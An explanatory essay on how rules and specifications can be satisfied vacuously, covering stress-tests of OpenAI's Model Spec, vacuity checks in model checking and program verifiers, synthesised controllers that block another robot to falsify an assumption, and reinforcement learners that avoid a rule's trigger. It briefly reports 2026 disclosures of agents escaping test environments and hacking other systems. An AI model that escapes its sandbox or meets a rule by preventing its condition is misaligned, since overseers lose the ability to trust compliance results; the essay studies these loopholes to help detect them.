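In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for weak points in the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two worthwhile values against each other, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. Twelve models answered each request, and the researchers measured how far the answers differed. They reasoned that models trained on the same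 document would disagree most where it gives the least guidance.

Three models judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. All five failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues traced many of these failures to conflicts between principles. For example, some requests carried risks that the Model Spec's list of restrictions didn't mention. Answering such a request could break the principles on safety, but refusing it broke the principle of assuming that users mean well.

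When every answer fails, it is mostly a sign that rules conflict or that readers interpret them differently. Scenarios where every answer passed are better evidence that the rules don't cover a situation. In a sample of 1,000 requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, all five passed 17.9% of the time. In one case, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. Every model refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges found no violation in any answer, because the document didn't specify how helpful a refusal should be.

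That may be acceptable, since a specification doesn't have to dictate every detail. It becomes a coverage gap only if one of the answers is unwanted. For example, a bare refusal to someone in danger is arguably unwanted.

The judges often disagreed about what the document required. Their overall agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a model left evolution and climate change out of a home-school science curriculum at the user's request, one judge found nothing false in the curriculum and another considered the omission a breach of factual accuracy. The rates also come from requests designed to be difficult, so they don't show how often ordinary conversations raise situations that no rule covers.

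### Leaving silence to judgement

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec include something close to a permissive closure rule for conversation. The model should refuse a request only if the document's restrictions, or instructions from someone authorized to give them, require it to. A September 2025 revision is more restrictive for agents that act on their own. They must stay within an agreed scope, which covers the goals they may pursue and the side effects they may cause.

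Anthropic's constitution, by Askell and colleagues, relies more on Claude's judgement. If a business's instructions don't cover what a user asks, Claude should generally help, after considering what the business would plausibly want. Where the constitution itself is unclear, Claude should choose the reading that makes the document most coherent as a whole, given its text and the reasons its authors offer. The constitution also has a short list of absolute prohibitions. Claude can always obey all of them at once by refusing, but the constitution says that refusing has drawbacks and can be the wrong choice.

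The main argument for judgement is that a closure rule treats all unforeseen cases alike, including the pancake recipe and the question about two medicines. A model with good judgement can see that the medicine question needs a careful answer, even if nobody wrote a rule about drug interactions.

The main argument against relying on judgement is that an overseer has little to check. If the instruction is to use good judgement, almost any answer is open to dispute, and the disagreements among Zhang and colleagues' judges suggest that adding a second model as overseer won't resolve this. Users can also argue with judgement more easily than with a fixed rule, and judgement is only as good as the model's values. If training has gone wrong unnoticed, the damage is least likely to show up as a violation in situations that no rule covers. Askell and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge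 that rules are more predictable and easier to evaluate, and they favour firm rules where mistakes would be very serious or where a model's judgement may not be reliable enough.

The best default for situations that no rule covers probably depends on what the model is about to do. Using judgement and leaning towards helping suits answers to questions, because allowing uncovered requests has a large benefit and most mistakes do limited harm. A restrictive default suits actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending money, provided that the agent can ask for permission. Neither default removes the need to look for gaps in the rules, because a helpful model with poor medical knowledge could still give the wrong answer about the two medicines in good faith.

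### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

Laws have the same problem when they exempt an activity. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on AI models before their release, except for testing in real-world conditions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The disclosures led to a dispute over whether the exemption covers such tests.

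The Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly. This weakens one argument against an exemption, which is that an agent attacking somebody else's computers is operating in the real world, whatever its developer intended.

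## How formal verification detects vacuous satisfaction

A mathematical formula leaves much less room for interpretation than a law such as the EU AI Act, but a design can still satisfy it vacuously. Chip designers learned this in the 1990s, and computer scientists then developed an automatic test. The test makes part of the formula harder to satisfy and checks whether the design still passes.

### Checking a formula against a model

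*Model checking* automatically checks whether a design obeys a rule. An engineer writes the rule as a formula and supplies a *model* of the design, which lists its possible states and the steps between them. A program called a model checker then determines whether every possible run of the model satisfies the formula.

These formulas use *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "Always A" means that A holds now and at every later step. "Eventually A" means that A holds now or at some later step. If several parts of a chip share a memory, the designer might require:

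always (request → eventually grant)

The arrow is the material conditional, applied at each step. Whenever a part of the chip requests the memory, a grant must eventually follow.

If some run of the model violates a formula, the model checker returns that run as a counterexample, and the engineer can see what went wrong. If every run satisfies the formula, most tools give no further information, as Ben-David and Kupferman's *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* points out. Suppose the formula requires every request to be granted, but the engineer described the surrounding hardware incorrectly, so that no request can ever occur in the model. The formula then holds, just as it would for a chip that grants every request.

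### Antecedent failure

*Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology* (Beatty and Bryant, 1994) verified the design of an existing 16-bit processor. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) credits it with the first formal description of vacuous satisfaction, under the name *antecedent failure*. A formula "always (A → B)" suffers from antecedent failure in a model if A is false in every state the model can reach. B then does not affect the result.

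In a 1997 report quoted by Gurfinkel and Chechik, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa wrote that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously when engineers first ran a model checker on a new design. They also reported that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the description of the chip's surroundings. The 20% figure is one company's rule of thumb for first runs, when engineers have had little chance to correct their models.

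The finding that vacuous passes always mattered doesn't transfer to chatbots. A chip's model covers everything the chip could do, and nobody writes a rule about requests for a chip that can't receive any. If a rule's condition can never occur in the model, someone has almost certainly made a mistake. But a chatbot's log covers only what users happened to ask, so a day without questions about doses may be normal.

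### The replacement test

Beer and colleagues extended the idea from conditions to other parts of a formula, and Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi generalised their method in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*. Under the general definition, a formula holds *vacuously* in a model if some part of it does not affect the result, meaning that the formula would still hold whatever replaced that part.

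Nobody can try every replacement, but when the part appears only once, its *polarity* makes this unnecessary. A part is positive if it lies inside an even number of negations (including none) and negative if it lies inside an odd number. Because "A → B" means "not A, or B", the condition A is negative and the requirement B is positive.

Making a positive part false can only make the formula harder to satisfy, and so can making a negative part true. If the formula survives the hardest replacement, it would survive any other. The test therefore works like this:

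1. Check that the original formula holds in the model.
2. Choose a part of the formula and count the negations around it.
3. Replace the part with "false" if its polarity is positive, or with "true" if it is negative.
4. Check this altered formula, called a *mutant*, in the same model. If the mutant holds, the original formula holds vacuously.
5. Repeat with the other parts.

Testing the smallest parts is enough, because if a larger part has no effect, neither does anything inside it. The request formula has two smallest parts, "request" and "grant", so the test takes two extra runs of the model checker.

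The test also works on a single trace, the step-by-step record of one run. For example, we can compare a trace containing only a request at step 2 and a grant at step 4 with a trace containing no events.

| Formula | Trace with a request | Trace without a request |
|---|---|---|
| Original: always (request → eventually grant) | Holds | Holds |
| "Grant" becomes false: always (not request) | Fails at step 2 | Holds |
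| "Request" becomes true: always (eventually grant) | Fails at step 5 | Fails at step 1 |

Replacing "grant" with "false" turns the formula into a ban on requests, because any request would then have to be followed by something impossible. The empty trace satisfies this ban, so it satisfies the original formula vacuously. The other trace violates both mutants, so both parts of the formula affect the result on that trace.

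A mutant holds in a model only if it holds on every trace. A single trace with a request is therefore enough for the model to pass the check for antecedent failure, even if requests are impossible in nearly every other trace.

When a mutant fails, the model checker returns a counterexample to it, which Beer and colleagues used as an *interesting witness*. The counterexample to the ban on requests is a run that contains a request. Since the original formula holds on every run, this one must also contain the grant. The engineer can read the run to see whether the design satisfies the formula in the intended way. For the dose rule, the equivalent would be a conversation in which a user asked about a dose and the chatbot advised checking with a clinician.

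### When vacuity is harmless

The general definition also flags designs that most engineers would consider correct. Ben-David and Kupferman describe a traffic light that must satisfy "always (car → eventually green)". Many lights turn green at regular intervals whether or not a car is waiting. Such a light also satisfies the mutant "always (eventually green)", so the test classifies the original formula as vacuous. Yet the requirement is tested, because cars arrive and get a green light, even though the light would have turned green without them.

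If a tool raises too many alarms like this, designers start to ignore even the ones that matter. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) therefore check only for antecedent failure, in a form extended to conditions that unfold over time. In their experience, it always indicates a real problem, and detecting it added negligible running time.

Ben-David and Kupferman keep all the alarms but rank them. They calculate how likely each mutant is to hold in a random run, where each signal is on or off with probability 1/2 at every step. The probability of no request in n steps is (1/2)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so "always (not request)" has probability 0. "Always (eventually grant)" has probability 1, because in an endless random run another grant always comes. The less likely a mutant is to hold by chance, the more suspicious it is that the design satisfies it, so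 the alarm about missing requests ranks above the one about regular grants.

Calculating these probabilities exactly can take a very long time, so Ben-David and Kupferman also propose a quick estimate that treats the parts of a formula as independent. The estimate can be wrong. For example, it gives "A and not A" a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, although that formula can never be true. They consider most such errors useful, because the errors tend to occur in oddly built formulas that somebody should look at anyway.

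They acknowledge that a low rank doesn't make an alarm harmless. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) discusses tools that build a system automatically from formulas. One of its examples is an arbiter, which decides which of two processes may use a shared resource. It must never grant access to both at once, and must eventually grant every request. A tool could satisfy these formulas with an arbiter that ignores requests and alternates between the two processes. This is the same pattern as the traffic light, but here the user probably didn't want it, since the arbiter grants access that nobody requested.

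Correcting the formula by hand is harder than it looks. Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest, as one repair, "always (request ↔ eventually grant)", where ↔ means "if and only if". But if there is no request at step 1 and there is one at step 2, this formula rules out any grant from step 1 onwards and also requires one at step 2 or later, so no arbiter could satisfy it. Kress-Gazit and Torfah also describe a more promising approach, in which the tool looks for a system that satisfies the formulas but none of their harder versions.

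### Parts that appear more than once

Polarity doesn't help when the same part of a formula appears both inside and outside a negation. Gurfinkel and Chechik give the example of a formula requiring that, from each state, a signal is either on in every possible next state or off in every possible next state.

Replacing "the signal is on" with "true" makes the first alternative always hold, and replacing it with "false" makes the second always hold. Both mutants therefore hold in every model, so a test that tried only these two values would always classify the formula as vacuous, even though whether the formula holds depends on how the signal behaves.

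A rule for a customer-service agent could have the same form, such as "approve both customers' refunds or refuse both". Replacing "approve" with always true or always false would make the agent treat the customers alike, so neither replacement could show whether the rule had any effect.

One remedy is to allow any other formula as a replacement for the signal, but this makes the result depend on irrelevant details. In a model with a single state that repeats forever, any replacement has one definite value at the next step, so the original formula counts as vacuous. Suppose the model gains an unrelated component with its own signal, which can be true or false at each step. Using the new signal as the replacement makes the formula fail, so the original no longer counts as vacuous, even though nothing about the original signal has changed.

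Gurfinkel and Chechik, building on work by Armoni and colleagues, instead replace the part with a fresh signal that can vary freely. They require the result to be the same in every model that behaves like the original, so adding an unrelated component makes no difference. In general, checking this stricter definition can take far more computation than checking the original formula, but for formulas that concern only what happens on all possible runs, detecting vacuous satisfaction is no harder than ordinary model checking.

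### Signals and time limits

For cars and other machines in which software controls physical parts, no general procedure can determine whether a design always obeys its formulas. Engineers therefore run simulations and check the recorded signals, such as speed, against formulas with time limits. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) adapted the vacuity test to these recordings.

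Suppose any request in the first 5 seconds must get an acknowledgement within 10 seconds. The test replaces this rule with a formula that is true only if no request occurs in the first 5 seconds. A recording that satisfies the formula is called a *vacuous signal* and provides no evidence about acknowledgements. It would still be vacuous if a request occurred at second 7, because the rule doesn't cover requests that late. Dokhanchi and colleagues call the period in which a condition can affect the result its *effective interval*.

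When one rule sits inside another, their algorithm adds the intervals together. One of their test requirements for a car has this structure:

- If the speed goes over 80 at some point in the first 40 seconds,
- and the engine speed then goes over 4,000 within the next 20 seconds,
- the car's speed must stay over 100 for the next 30 seconds.

The effective interval for the engine speed runs from 0 to 40 + 20 = 60 seconds, so the algorithm can miss a vacuous signal. Suppose the car exceeds 80 only around second 5, and the engine exceeds 4,000 only around second 50. Each event falls within its own effective interval, so the algorithm doesn't report either condition as having failed. But the engine event comes about 25 seconds too late to trigger the final requirement, so that requirement is never tested. Replacing it with "false" would reveal the problem, because the formula would still hold.

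Some faulty formulas can be detected without running a simulation. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* addresses the difficulty of defining vacuity when there is no system to check. Dokhanchi and colleagues detect such formulas by testing whether a formula is equivalent to one of its mutants, which are copies with a part changed. If it is, that part has no effect on whether any system satisfies the formula.

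They applied this and two related checks to 87 formulas from a study in which people used a graphical tool to write requirements for a car. Twenty of the participants had little or no experience with requirements, and ten worked with them in industry. The checks found 19 faulty formulas (22%). Five were impossible to satisfy or impossible to break, nine contained a redundant part, and five of the rest were vacuous. The other 68 weren't necessarily correct, because the checks can't detect mistakes such as a speed limit of 106 instead of 160. The checks can also be slow, taking 11 hours for one formula, although most took far less.

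Experience with logic doesn't prevent these mistakes. In a separate survey, a respondent with a background in formal logic had to write a formula requiring a car's speed to exceed 100 at some point in the first 30 seconds and then stay there for 20 seconds. The respondent used "if" where the requirement needed "and", so the formula only required a moment in the first 30 seconds at which, *if* the speed was over 100, it stayed there for 20 seconds. Every car satisfies this, so a tester using the formula would pass even a car that never moved. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in that period, the conditional is true at that moment because its condition is false. If the speed is over 100 throughout, it stays there for the 20 seconds after the start, so the conditional is true at the start.

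### Sanity checks in program verifiers

Tools that verify software use a simpler version of the test. Certora makes a verifier for *smart contracts*, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. In a Certora rule, the author states assumptions, runs the program and makes assertions about the result. The verifier looks for a case that meets the assumptions but breaks an assertion.

Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks (Solana)* gives the example of a rule that assumes an amount is both at least 2 and at most 1, then asserts that it equals 1. No amount meets both assumptions, so there is no case in which the assertion could fail, and the rule passes, as it would with any other assertion.

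The sanity check detects vacuous satisfaction by removing all the assertions and testing whether any case can reach the end of the rule. If none can, the tool displays a warning. Besides contradictory assumptions, this catches rules in which the program always crashes before the end. The check amounts to replacing the final assertion with "false", which could pass only if no case reached it.

Passing the sanity check is weak evidence that a rule is useful, because a single case is enough to pass. An author who accidentally assumed that the amount was exactly 2 would get no warning, even though the rule wouldn't cover any other amount. The check also tests only whether a case can reach the end of the rule. If an assertion applies only to amounts over 10, but the rule assumes that the amount is at most 5, a case can reach the end without the assertion ever applying. A separate test for each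 assertion would catch this. The check is optional, and a user who doesn't request it gets no warning even about the contradictory amounts.

### Specifications written by language models

Language models can write formal rules faster than people can review them, so automatic vacuity checks become more useful. A reachability check like Certora's, applied to each rule and tool, would have exposed the faulty ban on unknown recipients in Yu and colleagues' compiled rules, because no call to some of the tools could trigger the ban.

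The same problem affects mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its hypotheses, but not that the hypotheses are the ones the mathematician intended. Suppose a language model translates a claim about all whole numbers n below 5 into Lean and writes the hypothesis as "n − 5 < 0". Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 and no n satisfies the hypothesis. The theorem then has a valid proof whatever its conclusion, even if the original claim is false.

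A reviewer can guard against this by asking for one example that satisfies all the hypotheses. Here the reviewer would try n = 3 and find that it doesn't qualify. A program can also try to prove a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. If it succeeds, the theorem is vacuous, but if it fails, the contradiction may just be hard to find. An example is better evidence that the theorem isn't vacuous but, like Certora's single case, it doesn't show that the theorem covers everything it should.

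### Applying the test to rules in ordinary language

A company could use the replacement test on the dose rule if it recorded whether the user in each conversation asked about a dose and whether the answer advised checking with a clinician. Replacing the condition about advice with "false" turns the rule into "no user asked about a dose". If the log satisfies this new rule, no conversation in it tested the original one.

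The test works for exceptions too. Suppose the rule doesn't apply to nurses, so its condition is "the user asks about a dose and is not a nurse". "Nurse" is negated twice, once by the word "not" and once by being part of a condition, so its polarity is positive and replacing it with "false" makes the rule hardest to satisfy. The company would check the log again as if no user were a nurse. If the rule still held, the exception would have made no difference. If it failed, the failures would be the conversations that passed only because of the exception, where a false claim to be a nurse would matter most.

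Without such records, the company could test a model overseer by giving it a version of the dose rule with an impossible requirement, for example that the answer contain no words and also advise seeing a clinician. If the overseer still reported no violations, it must have found no dose questions, examined nothing, or misapplied the new requirement. This test is less reliable than replacing part of a formula, which leaves the meaning of the other parts unchanged. A language model reads the rule as a whole and might interpret the condition more narrowly to avoid an absurd result.

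Polarity can also be hard to work out from English. "Only discuss doses with nurses unless the question is urgent" has no explicit "not", and people could disagree about whether an urgent question from a nurse falls under the rule or the exception. Somebody has to settle that before counting negations. Agent rule languages such as the one by Wang and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty because each rule's trigger and conditions are written in code.

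A model checker can also show that a condition will never arise in a chip's model. There is no comparable model of what users might type, so a test on a log of conversations can show only that the condition didn't arise in those conversations.

The test also assumes the recorded facts are correct. If the overseer recognises some dose questions but misses others, such as the one about "white 500s", the mutant "no user asked about a dose" still fails, and the rule counts as properly tested.

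## Controllers that meet a specification by preventing its condition

The vacuity test examines an existing design. In *reactive synthesis*, an engineer writes only the formulas, and a program builds a controller that provably satisfies them. If the controller can influence whether a formula's condition holds, it can satisfy the formula by preventing the condition.

### Synthesis as a game

The engineer specifies a *guarantee* G, which the controller must achieve, and an *assumption* A about how the environment will behave. The program treats the controller and its environment as opponents in a game. It searches for a *strategy*, which fixes the controller's next move after any sequence of earlier moves, and accepts one only if A → G holds whatever the environment does. A is the applicability condition, and G is the requirement.

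Many tasks are impossible without assumptions about the environment. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) gives the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room in an apartment. No strategy can achieve this if a door stays shut forever, so the engineer assumes that every door keeps opening and requires the visits only if that assumption holds. But the robot could also stand next to a door and block it forever. The assumption would then be false, and the robot would satisfy the specification without cleaning another room.

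Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare such a controller to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured, and then injures one of the team's own players. In their formal example, a system must grant every request at the next step, assuming that requests never stop for good and that no new request arrives until the system has granted the last one. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because the environment must then either stop making requests or make one too early, and both break an assumption.

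### Two robots in a maze

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show a real tool doing this. GR(1) is a common class of specifications, typically of the form "if these things keep happening, those things must keep happening". Their example has two robots in a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the rows on the left and right, so a robot can change rows only in the middle.

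| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upper row** | Goal of the controlled robot | | Goal of the other robot |
| **Lower row** | Goal and start of the other robot | | Goal and start of the controlled robot |

The other robot moves first on each turn. Either robot can stay still or move one cell, but not into an occupied cell. The guarantee is that the controlled robot keeps visiting both of its goals, and the assumption is that the other robot keeps visiting both of its own. Without the assumption, the other robot could stay in the middle forever and make the task impossible.

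The intended strategy has four steps:

1. Wait in the lower right corner until the other robot reaches the upper row.
2. Move to the lower middle cell, and wait until the other robot reaches the upper right corner.
3. Move up, then left to the goal in the upper left corner.
4. Return in the same way once the other robot heads back down.

Each wait ends eventually because the other robot has to keep visiting its goals.

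Majumdar and colleagues gave this problem to a synthesis tool called slugs. In the resulting strategy, if the other robot moves on its first turn, the controlled robot goes to the lower left corner once the other robot has reached the upper row, and stays there forever. The other robot can then never visit that goal again. If the other robot doesn't move on its first turn, the controlled robot goes to the lower middle cell and stays there. The other robot can't leave its corner because there is a wall above it and the controlled robot is beside it.

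In both cases A is false, so A → G is true, although the controlled robot never reaches the upper left corner even once.

The tool worked correctly. It had a complete model of the maze, did not learn from data, and returned a strategy that provably satisfies the formula. The standard algorithm ranks positions by progress towards satisfying the implication. It can give the same rank to a position from which the controller can reach its goal and to one from which the controller can keep the assumption false forever.

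The researchers also changed the maze so that the other robot could move two cells at a time and jump over the controlled robot. This made blocking impossible, and the same algorithm then produced a strategy that did the task.

For AI oversight, the example supports only the conclusion that an optimiser may use either of two ways to make an implication true if its objective scores them equally. It doesn't show how often a learned policy would find a way to prevent a condition, or how often it would use it.

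### Checking the specification for loopholes

One remedy is to write assumptions that the controller can't make false. A specification is *well-separated* if no controller can force the environment to break the specification's assumptions. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) tested 79 specifications and found that a lack of well-separation was common.

The problem can be hard to see because each assumption may be reasonable on its own. The user guide for Tel Aviv University's Spectra synthesis tools gives an example with a motor and a sensor that detects stations. One assumption is that the sensor will always eventually detect a station again. Another is that its reading doesn't change while the motor is stopped. A controller can stop the motor between stations and leave it off, which makes the first assumption false. Spectra can detect this problem and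 identify a minimal set of assumptions that causes it.

An engineer could repair the example by assuming only that the sensor eventually finds a station *or the motor stops*. Stopping the motor would then make the assumption true, and the controller would still have to meet its guarantees. But in the original maze, one robot can block another, and an assumption that left this out would be wrong, so the tool has to search for a different kind of strategy.

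### Four goals for a controller

Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for handling assumptions. The maze can illustrate all of them.

| Goal | What it would mean in the maze |
|---|---|
| Be correct | Keep visiting both goals if the other robot keeps visiting its own |
| Don't be lazy | Keep visiting them if the other robot breaks down somewhere out of the way |
| Never give up | If the other robot blocks the route, be ready to pass in case it moves |
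| Cooperate | Leave the other robot able to reach its goals |

Standard synthesis pursues only correctness. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system whose specification applies only if fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. When 100 or more arrive, the specification is satisfied whatever the system does, so the system may stop serving planes altogether. The researchers compared eleven approaches, including the standard one, and found that none met all four of their goals.

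Some of these approaches rank the possible outcomes differently. Only the order of the numbers in each column matters.

| Outcome | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds, G holds | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A holds, G fails | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A fails, G holds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| A fails, G fails | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the standard scores, blocking the other robot is as good as doing the task. Blocking scores lower in the other two columns, but this may not change the strategy if the tool compares strategies only by their worst case. Suppose the other robot moves to the lower middle cell on its first turn and stays there forever. The controlled robot is then stuck in its corner, and both A and G fail whatever its strategy. The worst case is therefore equally bad for the intended strategy and the blocking one, so the tool could choose either.

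Pursuing one goal also doesn't secure the others. Work on never giving up often uses *admissible* strategies. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy does at least as well against every environment and better against at least one. *Admissibility Over Winning* (2024) develops a related kind of strategy for robots. Such a strategy always exists, and a program can compute it efficiently. But admissibility alone doesn't prevent blocking. The strategy from slugs blocks and is still admissible for A → G, because it satisfies A → G against every environment.

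### Requiring at least one real test

*Non-vacuous synthesis* applies the replacement test while the tool is still building the system, so each harder version of the formula must fail on at least one run. As *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023) explains, the tool derives the required examples from the formula itself. (LTL stands for linear temporal logic.)

In the maze, replacing a goal in G with "false" turns the formula into "A never holds". The strategy from slugs satisfies this on every run, so non-vacuous synthesis would reject it. This is an improvement, but a strategy passes if even one of its runs doesn't satisfy the new formula. The controlled robot could follow the intended strategy if the other robot sets off on its first turn, and otherwise trap the other robot in its corner. Some runs would then test the guarantee properly, but the task would still end whenever the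 other robot waited on its first turn.

*LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* instead lets users supply examples of good behaviour. A user could rule out this particular trap by adding a run in which the other robot starts late and both robots still reach their goals, but the user would have to think of that run first.

### Keeping the assumption possible

Majumdar and colleagues propose a stronger condition, *non-conflictingness*. At every point in the game, however the play has gone so far, the environment must still have some way to satisfy its assumption. Let L(f) be the set of infinite plays that can occur when the controller follows strategy f, and L(A) the set of plays on which A holds. The condition is

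prefixes of L(f) = prefixes of (L(f) ∩ L(A)),

where a prefix is the beginning of a play up to some finite point. The strategy must also satisfy A → G as before. Once the controlled robot has parked in the lower left corner for good, no continuation lets the other robot visit that corner again, so the strategy from slugs fails the condition. So does the strategy that traps a late starter.

An engineer can't get the same effect by adding another rule about what happens in a play. Such a rule sorts individual plays, or traces, into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but non-conflictingness depends on what else could have happened. Suppose that neither robot ever moves. The intended strategy allows this trace because it makes the controlled robot wait until the other sets off. A hostile strategy could produce the same trace. It would also wait while the other robot stayed still, but would occupy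 that robot's corner as soon as it had gone to the upper row. Only the intended strategy leaves the other robot able to reach its goals, but to tell the two apart, somebody has to examine the strategy or see what happens when the other robot moves.

The extra condition slows the computation, but not prohibitively. The standard algorithm finds the winning positions with three nested loops, each of which grows or shrinks a set of positions until the set stops changing, and the new algorithm uses four. When both algorithms handle positions in sets rather than one at a time, the number of steps each takes in the worst case grows roughly with the square of the number of positions. The researchers measured the difference on mazes of several sizes. A strategy's "states" in these tests are the situations it has to distinguish.

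| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 second | 1,401 states, 8 seconds |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

In this table, every strategy that the standard algorithm produced blocked the other robot. The blocking strategies also needed far fewer states, because a parked robot has little to keep track of. Anyone who chose the smallest correct controller would therefore have picked one that didn't do the task.

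Other researchers have extended the idea. *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (Hausmann and Piterman, 2024) studies games in which the controller must always achieve one objective and must keep a second one achievable if the environment cooperates. Setting the first to A → G and the second to A gives the robots' problem. In earlier methods, the memory a strategy needed could grow exponentially with the size of the second objective, and the paper reduces this to linear growth. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) shows how to build controllers that don't prevent any assumption from holding, even where the specification would let them.

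### When an open path isn't enough

Non-conflictingness requires only that the environment has some way to satisfy A, even if it can't use that way in practice. Majumdar and colleagues imagine that the other robot has to recharge in the lower left corner before it can go on to the upper right. Under the intended strategy, the controlled robot is then waiting in the lower middle cell and blocks the way back. The strategy is still non-conflicting, because the model doesn't include batteries and the path to the upper right is clear.

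The environment may also break an assumption on its own. If one door in the vacuum robot's apartment is permanently stuck, the assumption that every door keeps opening is false, and the robot no longer has to visit any room. A non-conflicting strategy doesn't prevent this. Krishna and colleagues point out that directly combining non-conflictingness with doing as much as possible in such cases takes a doubly exponential amount of computation, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially with the number of assumptions and guarantees.

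Their alternative is to prepare a separate strategy for every set of doors that might keep opening. Under each strategy, the robot visits as many rooms as those doors allow and blocks none of the doors. Ten doors would require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies, which is still far less computation than the direct approach needs. While the robot works, the software estimates from past openings which doors still open, and chooses among the strategies with probabilities based on those estimates. Krishna and colleagues prove that the software eventually settles on the best strategy for the doors that actually keep opening. In their tests this took a few hundred steps.

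The proof requires each door that keeps opening to reopen within some maximum interval. It also requires that where the robot goes doesn't affect which doors keep opening, as long as it doesn't block any. Somebody could therefore still defeat the method by opening a door only when the robot was in another room and shutting it whenever the robot came near.

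## Whether reinforcement learners avoid the conditions that trigger rules

Unlike the synthesis tool that trapped a robot in a maze, a *reinforcement learner* usually has no model of its surroundings. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually adjusts its *policy* (how it chooses actions) to collect more reward. It can still satisfy a conditional rule by avoiding the rule's condition, as the tool did. It is harder to tell whether the reward caused the avoidance, because a learner may stay away from a condition for reasons unrelated to the rule.

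### An optional duty on a frozen lake

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, tested this with a version of FrozenLake, a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to a goal without falling into holes. In this version, stepping on an optional activation square creates a duty to visit a reset square later. The full specification is:

eventually goal, and always not hole, and always (activation → eventually reset)

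Two routes reach the goal safely in eight moves. One passes through the activation square and later through the reset square, and the other goes around the activation square. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward, so success rates and rewards can't distinguish them.

Bacchiani distinguishes them by applying the replacement test from formal verification to the learner's successful runs. If reset were impossible, the last part of the formula would become a ban on the activation square. The route around that square would still satisfy the formula, but the route through it would not. The *vacuity score* of a policy is

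V = 1 − P(the run would fail if reset were impossible, given that it satisfies the original formula).

If a policy satisfies the formula in 80 runs out of 100, and 20 of those 80 runs include the activation square, its score is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. The score is undefined for a policy that never satisfies the formula.

A high vacuity score could mean that the learner went around the activation square or that the map left it no other route. The *environmental floor* distinguishes these explanations. It is the lowest vacuity score any policy could have while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. If a wall surrounded the activation square, every successful run would miss it and the floor would be 1, so a learner's score of 1 would not be evidence that it avoided the square. On the actual map the floor is 0, because a policy can always take the route through both squares. A learner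 that went around the activation square therefore had an equally good alternative, though this doesn't yet explain its choice.

### What the reward changed

Bacchiani compared three reward schemes:

- **Task-only:** the learner gets the game's ordinary reward, which ignores the formula.
- **Sparse:** the learner gets a single payment at the end of a run if the run satisfied the formula.
- **Shaped:** the learner gets the sparse payment plus adjustments along the way that reflect progress towards satisfying the formula.

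Each scheme had 50 training runs, each with a different *seed*, a number that fixes the random choices made in training. The learner kept a table of estimates of the future reward for each action in each situation.

Bacchiani took each policy's vacuity score and subtracted the average score of the other trained policies that did about equally well. Their probability of satisfying the formula had to be within 0.02 of the policy's, and their task reward had to differ from its reward by no more than 5% of the possible range. A positive result, or *excess*, means the policy satisfied the reset clause vacuously more often than those policies did on average.

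| Reward | Mean excess | 95% interval | Policies that avoided the activation square (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Task-only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The last column follows from the others. The map has no randomness, so if each trained policy always takes the same route, its vacuity score is either 0 or 1. Bacchiani reports a positive excess for 44 of the 50 sparse policies, and the three averages then fit the counts in the table. The remaining task-only policy has no score because it didn't satisfy the formula.

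Forty-nine of the 50 policies trained without the formula satisfied it anyway, more than half of them by missing the activation square. An auditor who saw only the 98% compliance rate might credit the rule with behaviour it did not cause.

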